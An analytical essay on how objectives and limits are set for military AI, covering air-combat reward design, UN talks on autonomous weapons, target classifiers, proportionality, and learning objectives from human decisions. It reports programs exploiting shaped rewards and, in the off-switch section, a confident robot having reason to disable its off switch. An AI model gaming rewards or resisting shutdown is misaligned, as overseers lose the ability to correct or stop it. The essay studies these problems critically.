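Lockheed Martin's team came second and published its reward terms in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). According to the paper, a program damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own aircraft's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet.

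A program that has just started learning almost never gets an opponent into that cone, so it might never receive a reward to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, which is called *reward shaping*. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that it tends to encourage behaviour that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". Reward shaping also limits what a program can discover, because the designer has filled in part of the solution. DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the simulation, trained their own best program by starting it on easier tasks and having it fight earlier versions of itself.

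Pope and colleagues relied heavily on shaping. They trained three specialist policies and a fourth that selected one of them ten times a second. They trained one specialist to get into a safe position behind the enemy and the other two mainly to shoot.

| Reward term | What it encourages | Position specialist | Shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Pointing at the enemy from behind its tail | Yes | No |
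| Aim | Pointing at the enemy from any side | No | Yes |
| Closing speed | Catching up from behind | Yes | No |
| Own gun position | Having the enemy in range and in the sights | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy's gun position | Staying out of the enemy's sights | Yes | Yes |
| Altitude | Staying well above the 1,000-foot floor | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum distance | Not overshooting the enemy | Yes | No |

The shooters' reward for aim didn't depend on which side of the enemy they were on. They still lost points for being in the enemy's sights, but they had no particular reason to approach from behind, and they learned to attack from every direction, even head-on. Pope and colleagues don't call this a mistake, and the more aggressive shooter did better than the position specialist when the aircraft started nose to nose. But the shooters' behavior shows that dropping one consideration from a reward can change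 a program's tactics.

The two shooters differed only in how the terms for gun position varied with distance. The factor that multiplied the reward for a shot fell from 4 at 1,000 feet to 2 at 2,900 feet for the aggressive shooter, and was 3 at any distance for the conservative one. The aggressive policy went for the most damaging shots and left itself open to counterattack, while the conservative policy held on to a scoring position even if it scored little. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and Pope and colleagues kept revising the rewards until the policies behaved as the team wanted. That is practical when a crash does no harm, but an army could not choose its weight for civilian casualties by trying out values on a real road.

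The winning program, Falco, came from a small company, Heron Systems. It beat an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft by five fights to none. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, it manoeuvred hard from the start to take difficult, high-angle shots, and the contest's commentators called it "hyperaggressive". The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* counts 213 kills against other programs for 16 losses. The contest suited this style because losing an aircraft meant losing only one fight and, as Pope and colleagues note, the simulation gave every program exact information with no sensor errors. Falco's tactics served DARPA's aim of finding out whether a program could win dogfights, but they would be a poor fit for an air force that could not accept losing 16 aircraft.

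Later designers have tried to close loopholes in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a program that learns to chase an aircraft, lock on and fire a missile. One of its five reward terms subtracts a ten-thousandth of a point for each unit of distance from the opponent, which encourages the program to get close. The program gets the final reward only if a missile brings the opponent down. It gets nothing for ramming the opponent, which could otherwise have earned as much as a successful shot.

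*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes hitting the boundary of the combat area so heavily that a program that does so after destroying two opponents should still finish with a negative total. The boundary might be just the edge of a map or might stand for a border that the government does not want the war to cross. But the designers made the penalty large because programs may hit the boundary only rarely during training, so a small penalty might have little influence on what they learn.

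This complicates the public scrutiny that TNO wants. In a planner's goal function, a weight of 100 on casualties would mean that one casualty counts as much as 100 tonnes of food. In a reward function, the same number might reflect how bad an event is, how rarely the program encounters it in training, or both. Members of parliament who read the reward function could not tell what the designers valued without also knowing how they trained the program.

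### Objectives that an operator can change

A project by Airbus and the German armed forces let an operator change a program's objective without retraining it. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which was trained to command up to ten companies in a simulated ground battle. The operator states a priority in words, which the program receives along with the map and the positions of both sides. It outputs commands built from a vocabulary of only 22 items, such as "attack", "move", "artillery" and the ten digits. Möbius and colleagues kept the vocabulary small because unused words made training very slow.

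During training, each priority had its own reward. The program started with one fixed objective and some extra rewards to help it learn. Later it received randomly chosen combinations of priorities, with a weight for each. It learned to associate the words with the behaviour that had earned rewards when those words were used. A full run took seven days and a billion simulated steps.

The same trained program moved its companies differently depending on whether the operator asked it to attack as quickly as possible or to keep its own losses as low as possible. Minimizing losses was the better strategy in most cases. Training with three priorities was slower at first than training with one but eventually gave better results, which Möbius and colleagues attribute to the wider range of tactics the program had tried.

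This restores some of the flexibility that a trained policy normally lacks. A commander could start a mission with an instruction to move under cover and change the priority to destroying the enemy once the fighting began. But the commander can choose only among priorities for which someone has already written a reward. Telling the program to limit losses among its own troops would not make it careful with villagers unless its training had also rewarded sparing them.

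Möbius and colleagues give a similar warning, using a hypothetical case. If units earn rewards only for eliminating enemies, and none for avoiding casualties or completing the mission, they may put killing ahead of everything else. The researchers hope that a separate reward for each objective will leave less room for such errors, although each reward can still omit something. They also found that changing the simulation itself can help with fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, and that this constrains the program more firmly than a reward does.

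## Stating limits as rules

Designers can discourage a system from crossing a limit by taking points off its score, as some air combat researchers did for crossing the edge of the map. They can also forbid the crossing by discarding every plan that includes it before the system compares scores. The two methods may lead to the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, but a system that only loses points may still cross the limit when the gain is unusually large.

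### Penalties and prohibitions

If EU(a) is the expected utility of an action a, a penalty has this form:

choose a to maximise EU(a) − λ × p(V | a)

Here p(V | a) is the probability that the action violates the limit, and λ is the number of points a violation costs. A prohibition has this form:

choose a to maximise EU(a), subject to p(V | a) ≤ δ

The δ is the highest probability of a violation that people will accept.

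Suppose an enemy mortar team is shelling the supply road from a field near the clinic. A drone strike on the team has a 5% chance of damaging the clinic, and holding fire scores zero. If the penalty λ is 1,000, that risk takes 50 points off the strike's score. If the limit δ is 1%, the system is not allowed to consider the strike.

| Gain from the strike | Score after the penalty | Choice with a penalty | Choice with a prohibition |
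|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 60 | 10 | Strike | Hold fire |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | Strike | Hold fire |

Under the penalty, the system will accept the risk to the clinic for any gain above 50 points. Raising λ to 100,000 only raises that threshold to 5,000 points. If designers know that no strike can ever gain more than 5,000 points, they can set λ at 500,000, which rules out any strike with more than a 1% risk. But the system would then deduct 500 points for a strike with a 0.1% risk, which the prohibition would permit, so it would turn down many strikes that its commander wants.

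Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, prefer prohibitions for this reason. They warn that a system guided by rewards may put a mission goal ahead of ethical behaviour, especially if it learned its rewards and policy from data.

Prohibitions have drawbacks too. Below the limit, the formula ignores risk, so the system would accept a 0.9% chance of hitting the clinic to gain one extra point. Designers can correct this by adding a modest penalty for the risks that the prohibition allows. Cases where every option breaks the limit are harder. If a drone's engine fails over a village where it is forbidden to come down, the formula rules out every option, so somebody needs to have chosen a fallback beforehand.

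Small risks also add up. If each strike has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% after ten strikes and 63% after a hundred. A limit on the risk of each strike therefore doesn't cap the overall risk unless another rule limits the number of strikes.

### Limits in American policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The annotated edition from the think tank CNAS (2023) shows that the directive covers design and testing as well as use. Engineers therefore have to build in the means of enforcing such limits before any commander sets them.

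The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive had passed by late September 2026, and it is unclear whether a new version has appeared. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) still cites the January 2023 version.

The United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, have produced a longer list of limits. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked from a draft that its chair revises between sessions. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), contains all the limits below.

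| Limit | Example on the supply road | What the weapon must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Armoured vehicles only | What each object is |
| Area | The four kilometres north of the river | Its own position and the target's |
| Duration | One hour after launch | The time |
| Number of engagements | Three | How often it has fired |
| No significant change to its own mission | It may not add trucks to its target list | Which of its settings define the mission |
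| Deactivation | It shuts down on command, or by itself after the hour | A radio signal or the time |

A clock and a counter are enough to enforce the limits on duration and number. An area limit needs a reliable position fix, which an enemy can deny by jamming satellite navigation. A limit on target type is the hardest to enforce, because the weapon has to interpret its sensor data.

States also disagree about how precisely people must choose the targets. Under the American directive, a weapon is only *semi-autonomous* if an operator has selected the "individual targets or specific target groups" it attacks. The phrase "specific group of targets" also caused difficulty in Geneva. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September 2026 that it means a group people have picked out, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class, such as armoured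 vehicles, and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommends limiting the classes, so that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can stop being targets. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon given the bus as a target in the morning might hit it in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians again, whereas a tank would still be a military object.

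This rule suits machines because an object's physical form usually shows whether it is a permitted target. The rule would also exclude a pickup truck with a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin, which insurgents on the supply road would be more likely to have than a tank. An army that accepted the rule would have to leave such targets to people.

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

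The limit on changing the mission is also open to interpretation. In September, Turkey stated on record that it understands the matching paragraph of the group's report to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Few people would object to a drone steering around a hill, but self-protection could be disputed. If a drone that may attack only tanks comes under rifle fire and shoots back, Turkey's reading could allow this, provided someone had authorised self-protection beforehand. Another state could argue that the drone had given itself a new type of target.

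The duty to stop or ask depends on the weapon detecting that conditions have changed. It can detect when its one-hour limit has passed. It probably can't detect that families have started using the road unless somebody foresaw this and gave it a way to recognise them. If the enemy jams the radio, the weapon can't contact an operator. Stopping is then the safe default for a drone hunting tanks, but it could be fatal for the crew of a ship under missile attack.

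### What states decided in November 2026

The UN limits do not yet bind any state. The December draft lists most of them as measures that states "should" take, and its outright prohibitions largely restate the existing law of war. According to the ICRC, the draft report circulated in July 2026 no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

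The report's definition leaves unclear which machines the limits would cover. It requires only that a system's weapons and technological components be "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects that the new wording could include a loose network whose sensors, analysis software and weapons change roles during a fight. For example, a camera on a bridge, a program that ranks threats and an armed drone might form an autonomous weapon for ten minutes, and people might not be able to identify that combination beforehand. A state that restricted only the drone would not restrict the program that identifies threats for it.

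In November the treaty's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. Most participating governments thought existing law was not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

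Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was scaled back during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts may still agree on useful wording, but the treaty works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can prevent that wording from becoming binding under it. Until it becomes binding, the limits on any particular weapon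 come from the general law of war and the owner's policy, which the owner can change.

### Turning a rule into instructions

Armed forces already filter targets by rule, though people do most of the filtering. NATO's joint targeting cycle narrows a pool of possible targets in stages, using military, legal and other criteria, until someone approves those that remain. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the late steps for the foreseeable future, such as matching an object against a profile that people wrote earlier, because a weapon has far less data and computing power than a headquarters. The drone on the supply road might therefore receive a profile of one type of vehicle and the coordinates of a valley. It would not receive the staff's reasons for choosing them, so it could not detect when those reasons no longer applied.

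Brutzman and colleagues, from the Naval Postgraduate School and two Raytheon companies, have developed a way to write a whole mission so that both officers and robots can read it. They organise it like the command of a ship. The strategic level determines what to do next, as a captain would. The tactical level runs tasks such as searching an area, and the execution level carries out orders such as "Left rudder 30 degrees". The approach grew out of two decades of work, including sea trials with underwater robots.

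In Brutzman and colleagues' *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language*, a mission is a flow chart of goals, and each goal can end in success, failure or a *constraint* exit. The robot takes the constraint exit when it detects that continuing would break an ethical limit. They separate this from failure because the right response is often different. A robot whose engine has failed may have to abandon the mission, but a robot that finds a fishing boat beside its target could move on to another goal, or consult its commander before using lethal force.

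Before launch, software translates the chart into formal logic and checks it. The software can prove that the vehicles can complete each goal and that no path through the mission breaks a constraint. An officer reading a long chart could easily miss a path that breaks one.

However, the translation can distort a rule. Brutzman and colleagues use OWL, a language in which a fact missing from the records may still be true. Suppose every strike must have a commander's approval, and the record of one strike names no commander. A program using OWL could infer that some unnamed commander approved it, instead of reporting an error. The team is exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid such inferences.

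A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the robot can perceive what it needs to. The mission file has a property called "canIdentify", which records that a vehicle can recognise a particular kind of violation before it happens. If someone enters this property for a robot that can't tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat, the proof still succeeds, and the robot may sink the fishing boat. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge this assumption.

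Devitt proposes that commanders write the rules for a system before it operates, in an advance control directive. People can't supervise a system that acts in milliseconds, and they lose concentration watching one that crosses an empty ocean for weeks. Commanders would therefore first experience the system's decisions at human speed in a simulator, which would speed up a slow system and slow down a fast one so that they could work through each decision. They would then authorise the system's future actions in the directive and remain responsible for them.

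Preparing directives in advance should produce better rules than a commander could write minutes before a launch. But the comparison with a patient's instructions to doctors is imperfect, because a commander's directive puts other people's lives at risk, while a patient decides about their own body. A doctor can also work out what the patient would have wanted in a case the instructions don't mention, whereas the machine itself has to match the situation to the text. Devitt describes a method for preparing directives and leaves the limits for each weapon to the people who use it.

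If-then rules can also set how much human control a weapon needs. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose basing this on the weapon's mission, its surroundings and the way it works, with strict control as the default. For example, the crew of a ship's gun that only shoots down missiles over open sea may need only a veto, but a person must choose each target if the gun could hit people on shore. Such rules adapt to circumstances better than a single standard for all weapons, but someone still has to detect that the ship has come close to shore.

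### When the classifier is wrong

A rule to attack only tanks depends on a *classifier*, the part of the software that decides whether an object is a tank. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are lawful targets. Its classifier misses 2% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on both lawful targets and other objects, and it examines 1,000 objects, 10 of which are lawful targets. On average, it correctly flags 9.8 of the targets and wrongly flags 19.8 of the other 990 objects. About two out of every three objects it flags are therefore not lawful targets, because lawful targets are so rare.

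| Conditions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets among 1,000 objects, 2% error | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% |
| 10 targets among 1,000 objects, 0.1% of other objects flagged | 9.8 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 10 targets among 50 objects, 2% error | 9.8 | 0.8 | 8% |

Sending the drone to a place with few other objects helps about as much here as cutting its false alarms to a twentieth. This is the best argument for limits on area and time, and it supports Wood's view that people can exercise control before launch. It also explains why simple rules can work for a gun defending a ship on the open sea, while the same accuracy would be disastrous in a town. The limit on engagements restricts the damage but doesn't make each strike more likely to hit the right target. With a maximum of three engagements, the drone in the first row would still hit two wrong objects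 on average.

A second classifier could check the first one's results. If it had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, only about 4% of the objects flagged by both would be wrong. But two classifiers trained on similar pictures may well mistake the same tractor for a tank, and an enemy who discovers how to fool one may be able to fool both.

Forbidding strikes above a certain risk doesn't solve this, because the system has to estimate the risk. If the drone assigns 99% confidence to everything it flags, every strike meets a 1% risk limit as written, including the 20 on the wrong objects.

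The law also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has found it. Before launch, an operator can check the target profile and the classifier's reliability, but not whether the particular vehicle the weapon finds is a tank. Either the machine carries out that part of the verification or a person has to return to it later.

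### Proportionality and casualty thresholds

The law of war contains both absolute prohibitions and trade-offs. No military gain makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately. But *proportionality* forbids an attack only if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so a larger advantage can make more harm lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* describes this body of law as balancing a state's interest in fighting effectively against its interest in minimising harm. A designer who replaces the proportionality test with a fixed limit on harm has changed the rule.

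A machine might estimate civilian harm fairly well. Human Rights Watch (2016), which opposes fully autonomous weapons, quotes a critic of its position who has no doubt that such weapons could calculate the likelihood of harming civilians near a target. But the critic thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to robustly assess the military advantage to be weighed against that harm.

Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying the mortar team near the clinic might be worth little on a quiet afternoon and a great deal an hour before a convoy passes. It may be worth less if the commander has a better way to protect the convoy. Even if a program could estimate both deaths and advantage perfectly, the law doesn't specify how many deaths are excessive for a given advantage. The program would need a weight like those in a goal function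 to compare them, and somebody would have to choose that weight.

Timing makes this more difficult. As Sari points out, people have to verify that a target is a military objective before they can judge whether attacking it is proportionate. If a weapon finds its own targets after launch, its operator usually can't have judged proportionality by the time of launch. The commander could judge the worst case instead. If destroying any tank in an empty valley tonight would be proportionate, the weapon needs no further judgement as long as the valley stays empty. This method is reasonable for a desert or the open sea, but it fails if refugees enter the valley and the weapon doesn't recognise them.

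Armed forces have sometimes used a simpler test, a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths. Suppose software may approve a strike only if it is expected to kill no more than five civilians. It could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy one parked motorcycle, which almost anyone would consider excessive. It would have to reject a strike expected to kill six civilians to destroy a rocket launcher about to fire on a barracks with 300 soldiers inside, although many commanders would judge that attack lawful.

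A program that maximises the number of targets destroyed, subject to this threshold, also gives no weight to whether a strike kills four civilians or none. It would not wait twenty minutes for a street to empty unless waiting helped it destroy more targets. The threshold applies to each strike separately, so it does not limit total deaths. If 200 strikes are each expected to kill four civilians, all of them meet the threshold, and together they are expected to kill 800.

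A threshold is safer as an extra check than as permission to strike. Suppose an officer judges the proportionality of every strike, and a more senior officer must also approve any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. The threshold then gives the senior officer a chance to stop a strike, but a lower estimate isn't enough to justify one. An army in a hurry may drop the first officer's judgement and keep only the number, because a program can check in a millisecond whether an estimate exceeds five.

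## Learning the objective from human decisions

People can have a system infer the objective from their choices instead of setting weights and thresholds in advance. This inference is never certain, so the system assigns a probability to each possible objective. When those objectives favor different actions, the system can act cautiously or ask a person.

### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a reward function from examples of good behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to rewards that people write. They argue that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the conditions the designer had in mind.

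In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and if it takes the reward literally it may drive straight in. But a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

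The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward a robot earns in the tests when it follows the written reward. A higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

The same reasoning applies to the convoy plan that cracks a bridge. With a weight of 100 on casualties, that plan scores 85 and the quiet-road plan 70, because the function has no term for the bridge. Suppose the staff tested the function only on roads without weak bridges. The system might then assign a 90% chance that they don't care about the bridge and a 10% chance that they value it at 100 points. The bridge-cracking plan still has the higher average score, at 75, but its score could be as low as −15, so a planner that guards against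 the worst case chooses the quiet road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because a robot that averages over possible rewards behaves as if it had one fixed reward, so its uncertainty doesn't affect its choices.

They tested the method in a simulated world of grid squares, 5% of them lava. It helped the robot avoid lava that the designer had forgotten about. When two sensors disagreed about which squares were the target, the robot went to one on which both agreed. The robot also avoided lava in a harder version with 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava was then likely to be labelled as target. Military software that sorts everything it detects into a fixed list of classes could have the same problem. If it labels a field clinic in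 a barn as "farm building", the planner has no sign that anything is new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. On the supply road, such a robot might refuse to take a newly built bypass. They expected that it would be better for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions when it is uncertain than to avoid whatever is unfamiliar.

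### When a system should ask first

*The Off-Switch Game*, an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), considers a robot that can act at once, ask a person to allow or stop its plan, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but is unsure what that is. If it were certain, it would have a reason to disable its off switch unless the person never made mistakes, because an intervention could only make things worse. If it is unsure, the person's decision gives it useful information.

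Suppose a system can jam a transmitter near the supply road. There is a 90% chance that the transmitter is an enemy radio, in which case jamming it is worth 10, and a 10% chance that it belongs to a hospital, in which case jamming it is worth −60. Doing nothing is worth zero. The expected value of jamming at once is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3

A system that simply maximised this average would jam. If it asks a reviewer who approves every enemy case and a share q of hospital cases, the expected value is:

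0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × q × (−60) = 9 − 6q

| Reviewer | Value of asking | Gain over jamming at once | Value if waiting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (q = 0) | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Approves 80% of hospital cases (q = 0.8) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Approves everything (q = 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Approves half of all cases at random | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, so any delay makes asking worse than jamming at once. With the 80% reviewer, asking is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 1.2 points, while with a perfect reviewer the limit is 6. Improving a careless reviewer's work may gain an army more than dropping the reviewer. Cutting q from 0.8 to 0.2 gains 3.6 points per case, which would justify a good deal of extra review time. Testing is needed to find out how well real reviewers do.

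In this example the system's uncertainty is about a fact, whereas in the original game the robot's uncertainty is about the person's preferences. The arithmetic is the same, and in both cases the gain comes from information that the reviewer has and the system lacks. An officer who sees only the system's summary of the signal can't add much, however careful the officer is.

The system's confidence also affects whether it asks. If it puts the chance of an enemy radio at 99%, jamming at once appears to be worth 9.3 and asking a perfect reviewer 9.9. If waiting reduces the value of asking by 1, to 8.9, the system won't ask. But if the true chance is still 90%, jamming is worth only 3, and asking would have been worth 8 even after the wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident systems will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective, with the loss from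 underconfidence growing with the number of actions the system has to choose between.

The paper also covers people who make mistakes. Its formula for the chance that a person approves an action worth U is:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

Here a higher β means a less reliable person. Under the formula, errors are rare when the stakes are high. With a β of 20, a reviewer would let the system jam a hospital only about 5% of the time. But a tired officer working through a long queue might make more mistakes on cases that merely look routine, whatever the stakes.

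A robot that defers to people only when it expects a better result from doing so can also conclude that it shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. No army would want a weapon to judge its commander equally unfit to switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. A robot with another source of information might also disable the switch, investigate by itself and then decide. Armed forces would therefore need a firm rule that the system must obey a stop command, and could use its calculation of whether to defer to decide when it should ask without being told to.

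### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Through its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, DARPA is trying to match algorithms to particular people. It began with battlefield *triage*, the choice of which casualties to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same hard scenarios and compare their answers. The programme concerns decisions on which competent experts disagree, and in a later notice to companies DARPA (2025) wrote, "We need to understand what to align to." In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to the algorithm.

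The programme describes people by *attributes*, which are tendencies that show up across many decisions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes.

| Attribute | What someone with a high score does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when that seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
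| Risk aversion | Prefers a safer result to a better average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

They gave language models a description of one attribute and asked for the choice that someone high or low in that attribute would make. They also sampled each model five times with the target description and five times with its opposite, counting each answer under the opposite description as a vote against that choice. The best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the target about half the time without a description, but with the descriptions and voting it matched 83% of high targets and 86% of low ones. Falcon 7B stayed at about half even with both.

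In the same team's *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), four newer general-purpose models scored between 66% and 75% with a description alone. Kaleido, a model built to judge how actions relate to human values, scored 83%. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief is more badly hurt. A model given no target treated the thief first. When it was told to give weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first.

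These scores show that models can act out a described tendency, which is much easier than matching a real medic. The scenario writers decided which answer went with which attribute, and meant the links to be obvious. Real people also have several tendencies at once. To handle such cases, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model score each option on every attribute in *Steerable Pluralism*, then used a simple formula to pick the option closest to the target profile. With their largest model, this method chose correctly 68% of the time on a dataset of chatbot answers, where guessing would give 50%, and 59% of the time on a dataset of moral questions. Accuracy generally fell as they added attributes. The formula also counts every attribute equally, so anyone who thinks fairness matters more than protocol would again have to set the weights by hand.

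Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile of a real person would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. They asked far fewer. They represented each person's answers as a probability distribution, because people with a strong tendency still make exceptions, and measured how far an algorithm's distribution differed from the person's. In a study of 32 medics, nurses, doctors and paramedics, a closer match did not significantly predict trust.

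The team then rewrote the scenarios and added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries. In the next study, a closer match on the priority people gave to saving the most lives predicted trust, but a closer match on the weight they gave to survivors' quality of life did not. When the team recalculated the results with a new way of scoring people, a closer match on each attribute predicted trust. That is encouraging, but the team developed the new scoring after seeing the weak result, so the scoring needs a fresh test.

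The strongest results come from the programme's evaluators. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 American military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The study measured whether people favour patients who weren't to blame for the situation, favour their own unit, protect their own safety, and leave current patients to search for more. Algorithms matched to a target profile came closer to it than unmatched ones did. This held for all four attributes and for profiles taken from real participants. The participants' answers also predicted what they did in a virtual reality exercise.

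A closer match predicted more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched algorithm and an unmatched one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. This doesn't show that they would rather delegate the decision than make it themselves.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. DARPA originally planned to move on to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity. Kitware, which builds some of the algorithms, says DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%.

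### Whose decisions to learn from

In the Moment measures disagreement between experts, but an army still has to decide how an algorithm should act when they disagree. Suppose six medics out of ten would stay with their current patient and four would search for other casualties. An algorithm that follows the majority always stays. One that reproduces the group's distribution stays 60% of the time, so a casualty's chances depend partly on a random draw. Copying one respected medic avoids both problems, but someone has to choose which medic to copy.

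Researchers can ask people about plenty of realistic triage cases, but decisions to use force are harder to collect. An officer who has ruled on 30 transmitters like the one in the jamming example will, on average, have seen three that belonged to hospitals, and has a 4% chance of having seen none. Simulations can supply more cases, but they can't fully reproduce the fear and exhaustion of combat. It also isn't obvious that a system should copy decisions made in that state, since the same officers might choose differently once rested.

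The records may also come from a different war from the one in which the system is used. In a 2025 book review for the Lieber Institute, *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem*, the US Army lawyer Benjamin Zeskind argues that data from Ukraine or the campaigns against terrorism would be a poor guide to a war in the South China Sea. A system could copy a habit from one theatre that commanders in another have dropped as ineffective. A commander's intent can also change with a single phone call, well before anyone retrains the system.

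Mistakes in the record can do more harm than gaps. Suppose a system learns from the reviewer who approved 80% of hospital cases, using the formula above with a β of 20. It would infer that jamming a hospital is worth about +28 to the reviewer, when the true value is −60. The reviewer may not have known whose transmitter it was. To avoid this error, the system would need a record of what the reviewer knew at each decision, which an ordinary approval log doesn't contain. Similarly, lawyers can remove decisions they know were unlawful, but an unlawful strike that nobody investigated looks the same in the record as any other approved strike.

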